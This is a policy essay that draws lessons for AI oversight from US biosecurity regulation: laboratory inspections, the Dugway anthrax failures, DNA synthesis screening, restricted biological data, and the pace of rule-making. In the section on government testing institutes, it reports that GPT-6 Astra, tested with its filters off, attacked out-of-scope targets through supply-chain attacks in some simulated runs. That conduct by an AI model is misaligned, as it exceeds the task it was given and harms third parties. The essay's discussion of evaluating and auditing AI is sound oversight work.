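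In *Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections*, Bjork and Sosin (2017) graded 2,267 faults from 296 inspections that CDC led in 2014 and 2015. At unannounced inspections, 21 percent of the biosafety faults were in the higher-risk grades, compared with 12 percent at announced ones. For security faults, the figures were 18 and 7 percent.

The likely explanation is that laboratories fix or hide their worst faults before a visit they know about. They also tend to cut back their work with select agents for announced inspections, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) on the Dugway shipments, so inspectors see less of the dangerous work. However, the same pattern would appear if CDC tended to make surprise visits to laboratories it already suspected. Sosin was a senior CDC official, but bias in the agency's favour probably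 doesn't explain the result, because it makes CDC's usual practice look too gentle.

CDC aimed to make 30 percent of its inspections unannounced. It missed that goal in 2013 and 2014 and exceeded it in 2015, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program*. In February 2017 the programme decided to make all of its shorter visits between renewals unannounced.

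Bjork and Sosin also found that commercial organisations had the highest median risk score per inspection, at 17, compared with 10 for universities and federal laboratories. This may be because companies do different work, but the scores don't support the idea that firms with a reputation to protect need less inspection than universities.

The AI equivalent of an unannounced laboratory inspection would be for an inspector to pick a few test runs from the past month and ask for the complete logs. If the developer didn't know which runs the inspector would choose, it couldn't tidy up in advance, as long as its staff couldn't edit the logs afterwards. An unannounced visit to a data centre would reveal little, because the building looks the same whatever the model is doing.

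### The people inside

No inspector is in the building for most of the year. The responsible official writes the safety and security plans, trains staff, runs a drill at least once a year and has every registered room inspected annually. The institution's biosafety committee reviews experiments that use recombinant DNA. The NIH Guidelines require this committee to have at least five members, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. An institution with NIH funding that does such experiments at biosafety level 3 or 4 must also employ a biological safety officer, who oversees inspections and reports problems, according to *Preclinical coronavirus studies and pathology*.

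Staff who inspect their own laboratory know things that a visitor can't learn in a week, such as which procedures their colleagues skip when they are in a hurry. But they seem to find fewer faults than outsiders do. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) compared internal and federal inspections at 20 laboratories. On average, the laboratories found faults in about one of the ten categories of rules relevant to an internal inspection, while the federal inspectors found faults in five. In every category where a laboratory found a fault, the federal inspectors found one too.

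Six of the 20 laboratories inspected themselves after the federal visit, so they may already have fixed what the inspectors found. The other 14 inspected themselves before the visit and could have found the same faults. A gap of that size is hard to dismiss, although the averages may not hold for the whole programme because the inspector general's staff didn't choose the laboratories at random.

Part of the reason is that official guidance didn't make clear which rules an internal inspection had to cover. Another laboratory in the review had done no internal inspections for three years because its previous responsible official hadn't understood the job. Some federal inspectors also blamed organisations' unwillingness to report bad results about themselves.

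An AI developer's safety team is in much the same position. Its members know the model better than anyone else, so a regulator should listen to them but expect their reports to be incomplete, even if every sentence is honest.

### What went wrong at Dugway

The U.S. Army's laboratory at Dugway killed anthrax spores with radiation so that other laboratories could use them to develop defences. It then tested each batch and issued a "death certificate". The Army counted 86 batches between 2004 and 2015, all of which passed. In May 2015 a private company found live spores in material it had received. Dugway retested the 33 batches it still had, using a new CDC method, and found live spores in 17.

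The anthrax batches in the 2015 Dugway scandal had passed their tests. In April 2007, however, Dugway certified a shipment as dead although its own test had found live anthrax, a lawyer for the health department's inspector general told Congress, according to Federal News Network.

The two failures need different remedies. In 2007 the internal check worked, but Dugway ignored the result. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that a laboratory might find it harder to ignore a result from a third party, which seems right. But a third party using the same test might well have passed the later batches too.

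Testing spores uses them up, so a laboratory can test only a sample of each batch. If a batch contains ten live spores, evenly mixed, and the laboratory tests 5 percent of it, there is about a 60 percent chance that the sample contains none of them. The Army also thought damaged spores might have repaired themselves after the test. The AAMC's *House Panel Explores DOD Anthrax Shipments* reports that a CDC official told Congress his agency didn't know whether Dugway's staff had done the test badly or whether scientists understood spores too poorly for the test to be reliable.

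The Washington Times (2015) reported that Dugway staff told investigators only 2 or 3 percent of samples survived radiation, but records showed that closer to 20 percent did. A failure rate that high should have made somebody doubt the method. The U.S. Army also found that some staff had manipulated documents, including death certificates, or filled them in carelessly, and that a "culture of complacency" had existed since at least 2008. Inspectors missed these problems because they checked the written procedures and the condition of the building, but didn't review how Dugway produced the spores.

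In both 2007 and 2015, a recipient discovered the live anthrax by testing it. This is the best argument in the biological record for outside testing. It also suggests that an outside evaluator of AI should design its own tests, because rerunning the developer's would repeat the developer's mistakes. The evaluator should also test the safeguards directly, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside a supposedly sealed environment. Unlike Dugway, evaluators can test as often as they like without using up what they are testing. But they still see only a sample of what a model might do, and even a large number of tests can miss a rare behaviour.

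### Government inspecting itself

CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that hold select agents, so each could end up inspecting itself. In 2003 CDC moved its inspectors to an office that had no such laboratories. The two agencies later agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories and CDC would lead inspections of the agriculture department's. GAO found that APHIS had since led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories because its officials had overlooked the agreement. CDC staff also continued to take part in inspections of CDC laboratories because they knew more about human diseases than APHIS did, so APHIS's shortage of expertise made those inspections less independent.

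Government laboratories also seemed to face lighter penalties. Only one of the ten registrations the programme suspended or revoked up to 2016 belonged to a federal laboratory, and neither department had ever fined a federal laboratory. The health department's inspector general saw little point in fines that moved money from one part of government to another, and thought supervised corrections worked better.

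Britain avoids some of these conflicts. The Health and Safety Executive isn't part of the same agency as any laboratory it inspects, and its inspectors can ask committees of outside experts for advice. One benefit of the American arrangement is that an inspector puzzled by a new technique can ask a CDC scientist about it. An AI regulator with no researchers of its own might have to ask the companies it regulates.

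### Government institutes that test AI

Private companies train most frontier models, so an AI inspector is unlikely to have to inspect a colleague. Hiring inspectors is difficult, however. Anderson-Samways and Acharya noted in 2023 that governments had struggled to recruit AI specialists, and the companies that most need inspecting can offer the same people far higher salaries.

Britain's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) shows what a government can do once it has such people. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, sometimes with unusual access. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of the simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task through software they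 rely on (a supply-chain attack), though nobody had asked it to. Few outsiders could have obtained that result, because the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. It depends on developers' goodwill, and a developer that dislikes its findings can give it less access next time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models by agreement with the companies, and belongs to a standards agency with no power to regulate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) described developers' safety efforts, including their work with government institutes, as fundamentally voluntary. It warned that outsiders had no way to verify whether companies followed their own safety frameworks.

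That description no longer fits Europe, where the European Commission can now test models, including their source code, through its AI Office. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can therefore use skills it hasn't managed to hire, while the power to insist on access stays with a public body.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up medical research and ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, the Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide two-thirds of its money if they give all they have offered. Their support for vaccine work is generous, but using their money to test their own models would create a conflict of interest. The government could reduce this problem by taking the money in advance, with no right for the companies to withdraw it, and by using only public money for any work that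 might lead to restrictions on a donor.

### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

Some developers have voluntarily begun to give outside reviewers access. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first of its kind. This approach is sensible because a public report can't describe in detail how a model might help someone make a weapon, and without outside review, readers have to trust that the missing passages support the conclusion.

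This kind of review still starts from the developer's own document. A reviewer can notice when the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, but will struggle to notice a problem the developer never recorded. The inspectors who read Dugway's written procedures had the same difficulty.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, might do better because they could see the work itself and not only the report. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). These were voluntary promises without legal backing.

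Such evaluators would combine some of a responsible official's daily knowledge with an outsider's freedom to complain. They might gradually lose that freedom. People who share an office with a team for a year start to see its problems from its point of view, and some will hope for a job there. The US nuclear regulator employs the inspectors it stations at power plants and moves them to another plant after some years. A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, perhaps when they have found something serious.

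Security is a reasonable objection to all such access, because each additional person who can use a model without its safeguards might misuse it or leak what they learn. Background checks like those for people who handle select agents would help, and most evaluators could work on the company's computers without holding a copy of the parameters.

### What the audit rules require

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators in assessing a new model. It doesn't require them to hire any, so a developer that involves outsiders very little can apparently comply by disclosing that. An earlier California bill would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

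The White House accord goes further, since it provides for a board committee as well as an external auditor. But it has no legal force, so the government couldn't use it to punish a company that dismissed its auditor.

Europe's code of practice has a more practical requirement. A developer that signs its safety chapter must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators for a model with systemic risk. It may go without them if the model is similar to one already proved safe, or if it has searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception is realistic because there are few such evaluators, but it will make the requirement weakest for new kinds of danger, which hardly anyone yet has the skills to test for.

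### Who chooses the auditor

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory picked its own. For the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories polluted less.

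A pollution reading is easier to check by repeating it than a measurement of a model's danger, so AI evaluators would have more room for honest disagreement and for convenient errors. But the main features of the experiment would be easy to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a public fund, which the regulator could use to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. Evaluators should report to the regulator and the company at the same time, so that the company can't hold back a bad result. The regulator could also have a second team repeat some of the tests without seeing the first team's conclusions.

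An AI regulator would find it hard to avoid conflicts of interest altogether. Many people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one. If the regulator excluded all of them, it might not have enough people left to do the tests. It would do better to ban evaluators from owning shares in developers, require them to declare past employers, and make them wait a year or so before joining a company they have tested.

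Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that federal inspectors can do a good job in a complex technical field if they get continuing training and regular outside advice. The inspectors' powers would transfer to AI quite easily, because a law could let officials enter without notice, see any record and stop dangerous work whatever the technology. Their expertise is much harder to reproduce, and even well-qualified select agent inspectors rarely examined whether a laboratory's methods worked. An AI regulator could buy most of its testing from outside, but it would still need a small permanent staff who could design an evaluation themselves, so that it could judge whether the evaluations it bought were careful.

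## Controlling access to dangerous materials, data and models

Much of biosecurity assumes that a dangerous material exists in a limited number of places, which is why select agent inspectors count vials. If officials know those places, they can require locks, limit who goes in and track each sample that leaves. International agreement allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to hold the smallpox virus. Yet in 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of it from the 1950s.

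### Stock lists and transfers

Federal regulations require a laboratory registered for select agents to keep a list of all the agents it has in long-term storage. The list records each agent's name, quantity, source and freezer, and who took it out or put it back. It doesn't include cultures that scientists are growing, because the number of bacteria in a dish changes by the hour.

Before a sample moves to another laboratory, officials must approve the transfer, and they do so only if the recipient is registered to hold the agent it contains. The approval lasts 30 days. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and alert officials if the parcel is 48 hours late. A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must report it at once, even if it later finds the sample.

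These rules track shipments well only when the labels are accurate. Dugway shipped live anthrax labelled as dead, so nobody requested transfer approval. The system also has no record of people who never register. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, unlicensed biological laboratories have operated in the US until someone found them by accident, and border agents can seize suspect material but have no standard way to identify it.

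### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The assumption that dangerous materials are kept in a countable number of places gets much weaker once a pathogen's genetic sequence is public, because a skilled person may be able to make the pathogen without a stored sample. Scientists have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) recall in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that in 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't vetted the order properly. That year a federal advisory board recommended concentrating on the step where a digital sequence is made into a physical molecule. Governments can count the companies that do this, unlike the copies of a sequence.

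DNA suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a database of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they check the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Under ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from the US health department, anyone who later passes on DNA containing such a sequence should also verify the recipient and keep a record, much as a select agent laboratory does. AI-designed sequences have exposed weaknesses in screening, so suppliers will have to keep improving it.

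American DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a DNA synthesis company, asks for regulation of his own industry.

On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 policy on synthetic DNA and RNA with a stricter one. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a post by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who each customer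 is, report any order the software flags to the authorities, and keep their records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

| | Who has to screen | Legal force | Position in late 2026 |
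|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers that want customers with federal life-science funding | Funding condition | Phased in, with full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, though the guidance addresses all suppliers and users | Voluntary | Guidance dates from October 2024 |
| European Union | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Law, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue | Proposal from December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |

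The American policy has the same gap as the July 2026 policy on dangerous research. A privately funded company can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) described American researchers' reactions for readers in China. Gigi Gronvall worried about the many benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages manufacturers to take them back but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work.

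Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill would direct the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House bill, introduced on 31 August, went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term.

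The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking for compulsory screening. The letter was easy for them to sign because, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out, the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and not on AI developers.

Britain's guidance is voluntary but fairly detailed. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, it asks suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their information every 18 months. For some sequences, customers should also prove they may legally hold them.

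*Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) supports the EU proposal with a RAND Europe estimate that compulsory screening would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. Such estimates depend on how often somebody would otherwise cause an outbreak, and experts' answers to a similar question differed 200-fold. Still, a rule with gaps would plausibly achieve far less than one without gaps, since a determined buyer needs only one careless supplier.

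China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Mehta and Hopkins are fairly optimistic that US rules can influence foreign suppliers, because American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of purchases and suppliers would screen orders to keep those customers. They think rules for the whole US market could plausibly reach about half of global orders. Outside that market, the law is patchy. France has added synthetic DNA to its lists of controlled microbes without telling suppliers how to screen for it, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, while Singapore covers it in export law but not in the law on domestic use.

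### Chips and data centres

AI also depends on physical equipment. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres too large to hide, so a government can find out who has the chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has repeatedly changed which chips it restricts.

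A regulator can learn less from an inventory of chips than from an inventory of anthrax. Anthrax is dangerous whatever its owner intends, whereas the same chips can train a weather model one week and a hacking agent the next. An inventory of chips shows who could train a frontier model, but a regulator would need records of large training runs to know what anyone is training. Companies that rent out chips could also vet their largest customers, as DNA suppliers vet theirs.

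Chip controls also do little to limit the use of a model once it has been trained. Running a model takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train it, so someone who downloads a published model can rent enough chips to run it without attracting attention.

### Guarding a model's parameters

Until someone copies a model's parameters, the developer can protect them much as a laboratory protects pathogens in a freezer. It can keep them on a few computers, require two people to approve any export, and limit how quickly data can leave the building. The limit is useful because a frontier model's parameters fill a very large file, so stealing them would take longer and the security team would have more time to notice.

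The select agent rule on transfers would fit AI almost unchanged. Developers sometimes place their models in other companies' data centres, perhaps in another country. A regulator could require approval for each such transfer and grant it only if the recipient's security matched the developer's. This rule would be easier to enforce than one about theft, because both parties are known companies that want to stay in business.

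Employees are harder to guard against than outsiders. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate risk because insiders can get past the controls that stop everyone else. Background checks help a little, and so does giving very few people access to the complete file.

### Trusted access for vetted users

If a developer keeps a model's parameters, customers can use the model only through the developer's service, and the developer can give different customers access to different abilities. OpenAI did this when it restricted GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Under such a trusted-access scheme, a vaccine researcher might prove who they are and what they work on, and the developer would switch off some of the filters that block virology questions. The developer can monitor how the researcher uses the model and withdraw the permission within seconds, which a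 supplier of biological materials cannot do once a vial is in the post.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe monitoring tools for sensitive biological data that would also suit AI services. Software can flag a user who logs in from an unexpected country, or who downloads an unusual amount a week before leaving their job. Decoy files that no legitimate project would need can reveal an intruder. These tools don't always require anyone to read the user's work, but without a good record of normal behaviour they will flag too many innocent people.

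Vetting works less well for a conversation with an AI model than for a DNA order. An order contains a sequence that software can compare with a list of dangerous ones, while a question about growing cells could come from a cancer researcher or a poisoner. The developer therefore has to rely more on who the user is. This favours people at well-known institutions over independent researchers, and it fails if someone steals a trusted user's account.

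### Withholding data

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The model then did poorly on tasks involving the genomes of viruses that infect people. Other researchers were later able to restore some of that ability because Evo 2's parameters were open and the virus data were available elsewhere.

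In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict data at the source, before any AI developer obtains it. The level would depend on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
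| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist outside a host or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approved projects in a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | As level 3, with screening in advance and closer monitoring |

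In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and someone checks the results before they are released. Researchers in England already study health records this way. For the most hazardous data, a scientist could train a model inside the environment but couldn't take the model's parameters out.

The proposal would cover only new data, and the restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. An independent board would write the rules for both private and public research. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and have the right to appeal them.

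Leaving old data alone is realistic, since nobody can recall sequences that laboratories around the world have already copied, but it limits what the scheme can achieve. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous abilities depend on measurements of what viruses do, many of which scientists have yet to make. But some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce. If future models can learn enough from public sequences, the higher levels will protect the wrong data, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme would then need revision.

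Restricting training data suits specialised biological models best, because measurements of a virus are expensive to produce and have few ordinary uses. A general-purpose model learns to hack and to program from mostly the same code and documentation, so a developer probably couldn't remove one skill without damaging the other.

### A stolen vial and a published model

Suppose a thief takes a vial of plague bacteria from a laboratory and, in the same week, a company publishes the parameters of a model that can guide a novice through making a virus.

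A laboratory will probably notice at its next stock check if a whole vial has been stolen. A company that publishes a model knows that the model is out, but it can't see who gets a copy from somebody else or what they do with it. If a later test shows that the model is more dangerous than the company thought, the company won't know whom to investigate.

Police have some chance of containing a stolen plague sample. They know what is missing, the thief has to keep the bacteria alive, and doctors can watch for cases and treat them with antibiotics. A website that hosts an open-weight model can delete it, but by then thousands of people may have copies. Licence terms are a weak barrier. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Users can also cheaply remove the safeguards inside a model,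 and even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident when they adapt the model to a new task.

If the police recover a stolen vial of a dangerous pathogen, they can destroy it, though they may never be sure that the thief hadn't grown more. A company that publishes a dangerous AI model can't reverse the publication at all. It can release a safer version, but the people it is worried about will ignore the new one.

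If someone steals a closed model, access logs might reveal the theft, and a thief who wants an advantage over others has a reason not to share the file. But the developer would have to take the thief's word that no other copies existed.

An open-weight model is more like a published genome than a stolen vial of a pathogen, because nobody can take back information once it is public. Governments have responded to dangerous biological information by screening the physical products a person would need to use it. A check on DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got advice from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. It does nothing about cyberattacks, because an attacker may need only a computer. The nearest equivalent for cyberattacks is to fix vulnerable software before the model's weights are public.

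### What four months would buy

Restricting access to one developer's model, even perfectly, helps only until somebody else publishes a similar one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. With that lag, a newly dangerous ability that a company limited to vetted users in January might be available for anyone to download in May. The new American rules on DNA screening will take 340 days to come fully into force, nearly three times as long as the lag.

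This inference assumes that dangerous abilities spread at the same rate as general ones, which may not be true. A 2024 Epoch study, which Özcan and colleagues cite, found gaps of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. An open developer that left virus data out of training might take much longer to match a closed model in virology than in programming. The inference also assumes that the past gap will continue, but the gap depends on the decisions of a few companies. If the leading open developers stopped publishing their best models, it would widen at once.

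How long a developer has before an open model catches up also depends on when the gap starts. If it starts at release, a developer that spends three months testing a model in private has seven months. Restricting access may also slow competitors, because they can't obtain the model's answers to train their own models.

Four months is enough time to repair many software flaws if the vetted users include the people who maintain the software. It is probably too short for another laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices. They did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025, and the results came out in February 2026.

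### Openness and the cost of restricting it

Open models let outside researchers study the parameters directly, which is useful for both safety research and science. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to a company. Users can also keep a version that works for them, whatever the developer later decides.

These models are popular. In mid-2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text, according to Özcan and colleagues. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. The number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America also rose sharply. Evidence of the models' economic value is still mostly indirect. But if every developer kept its models' parameters private, many of these contributors would have no comparable model or would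 depend on a foreign company for access.

Access restrictions burden even the researchers who get access. NIH requires approval for the use of some human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that its committees can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and they can rarely appeal. Under the Biosecurity Data Levels, vaccine developers would often need data from levels 3 and 4, so some of the most useful research would face the most checks. Secure research environments with enough computing power to train AI are expensive. The paper recommends that Congress fund one because small laboratories couldn't afford to.

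These drawbacks are a reason to restrict very little, but they don't justify publishing everything. At present, access to AI tools depends little on how dangerous they are. The survey of biological AI tools that Chan and colleagues cite found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easily people could get it. Özcan and colleagues say the same is true of general-purpose models, since one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

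One proposal is to make openness depend on evidence of safety, with different degrees of access for different levels of risk. A determined user could remove a published model's safeguards and train it on the data its developer left out, so the evidence has to cover that altered version. The developer could build and test the altered version itself, and publish the original only if the altered one added little to what people can already download. As with capability thresholds, the developer should compare it with models from a fixed year, so that many small increases can't add up to a large one unnoticed.

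## Updating rules, and pausing work, when progress is fast

A safety test or access rule that suits this year's models may be out of date when the next ones arrive. A reactive rule follows an event, such as an accident or an attack. An anticipatory rule is made before the harm it is meant to prevent occurs. An adaptive rule has a set process for revision, such as a review date or a committee that can change it. A rule can be both reactive and adaptive. For example, Congress wrote the select agent laws after attacks, but it also ordered regular reviews of the list of agents.

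*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) discusses the "pacing problem", the difficulty governments have in keeping up with new technology. Companies know more about their products than officials do and can pay higher salaries, and industries that benefit from existing rules lobby to keep them. Governments also face the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to change while it is new and its effects are unknown, but hard to change once its effects are clear, because people have come to depend on it. The survey compares this with the power lines that spread unregulated through New York in the late nineteenth century and killed a number of people.

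### How the select agent rules followed events

Anderson-Samways and Acharya rightly call the Select Agent Program largely reactive, but they get the order of events at its origin wrong. They say the government wrote the first rules, on transfers, in response to a "vaccine hoax" by Larry Wayne Harris, but those rules had already been in force for ten months when that episode took place in February 1998. The FBI arrested Harris near Las Vegas with what an informant had described as weapons-grade anthrax, which turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain.

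An earlier case involving Harris did influence Congress. In May 1995 Harris, a laboratory worker from Ohio with links to white supremacists, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria by post. Possessing plague was not in itself a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. In April 1996 Congress passed an antiterrorism law that told the health department to regulate transfers of dangerous agents. The law was also a response to the Oklahoma City bombing and the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground.

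Each new rule dealt with the weakness that the last case exposed. Harris had bought his bacteria, so Congress regulated transfers. It extended the rules to possession in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, and stricter checks on staff who handle the most dangerous agents followed in 2012.

When legislators write a rule in response to an attack, they know the danger is real, and companies find it harder to argue that the rule is unnecessary. But somebody has to be harmed first, and the rule may fit that attack better than the next one. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite research which found that biosecurity policy changes more slowly than any other regulation of the life sciences, perhaps because so much of it is in legislation.

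A government can also prepare to react quickly, for instance by requiring companies to disclose their tests and keeping control of advanced chips. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many safety advocates had concentrated on such measures because little else seemed possible, but that these measures were no longer enough. He wanted compulsory tests for the most serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

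### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

The rules on recombinant DNA came before any known harm. In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't naturally have. The biologists were worried because the bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut.

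As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions matched to its estimated risk, though a few experiments remained off limits. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

NIH turned these ideas into its Guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited several kinds of experiment and required strict containment for many others. In 1977, specialists at a workshop concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In a maximum-containment laboratory, NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and found that the altered bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the Guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, until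 most experiments were exempt or needed only local oversight.

This worked well for two reasons. Scientists who disliked the strict rules could get them relaxed by producing evidence, which gave them a reason to do safety experiments. NIH could also revise the Guidelines after consulting the public and an advisory committee, without a vote in Congress. Besides the evidence, the laws Congress was considering and American biologists' worry about falling behind foreign competitors also influenced the revisions.

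Asilomar is a weaker precedent for AI than it may seem. The evidence supported loosening the rules, which most people in the field wanted anyway, so we don't know whether NIH would have tightened them as readily. The AI incidents of 2026 support tighter rules, which companies would have to pay to follow. Reassuring results about the laboratory strain of *E. coli* also stayed valid because the strain changed little between 1975 and 1979, whereas a reassuring test of one AI model may reveal little about the next. Finally, the scientists at Asilomar mostly discussed accidents and left deliberate misuse aside.

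### The arithmetic of delay

Until recently, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every seven months, according to METR's measurements, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, or about eight times a year.

| Delay | Growth if the quantity doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
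|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 441 days | 4 times | 12 times |
| 549 days | 6 times | 23 times |
| Two years | 11 times | 64 times |

The law requires a review of the select agent list at least every two years, but changing the rules can take much longer. In March 2020 the health and agriculture departments asked for public comment on one set of changes, and they published the final rules in December 2024. The pandemic probably explains part of that delay.

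An executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025 gave officials 120 days to replace the policy on dangerous biological research, but the U.S. Government approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, after 441 days. The order also allowed 90 days for a new policy on screening synthetic DNA, but that policy took 549 days.

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. When Trump signed the order, the best available model could complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. By the spring of 2026, while officials were still working on the research policy, that task length had risen to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

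These numbers have several limitations, most of which METR acknowledges. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear goals, unlike much real work. METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests, so the true increase could be larger. In March 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated the scores of recent models by up to about a fifth.

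METR's measure also tracks capability, not danger. AI that can complete tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as likely to cause a disaster, because the risk also depends on safeguards, who can use the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. In the laboratory trial, novices with the models of mid-2025 finished no more often than novices without them, although the measure had been rising for years. But a danger could appear suddenly when a model becomes able to do the last step of a task it previously couldn't finish.

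Progress may also speed up. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

Writing the biological policy in 120 days might not have been better, because a rushed ban could have stopped useful research, and scientists already find the wording of the slower one unclear. But the delay is a reason to keep the details most likely to change out of legislation. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold without a new act of parliament. California's law requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature must still adopt them.

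A regulator could also review the rules whenever a model passes a stated test, causes a serious incident, or does something else important, and keep the calendar review as a backstop. The select agent rules already allow urgent changes. In 2016, CDC added the relative of the anthrax bacterium without first holding the usual consultation. A similar power would be useful in AI only if someone were monitoring for the events that should trigger it.

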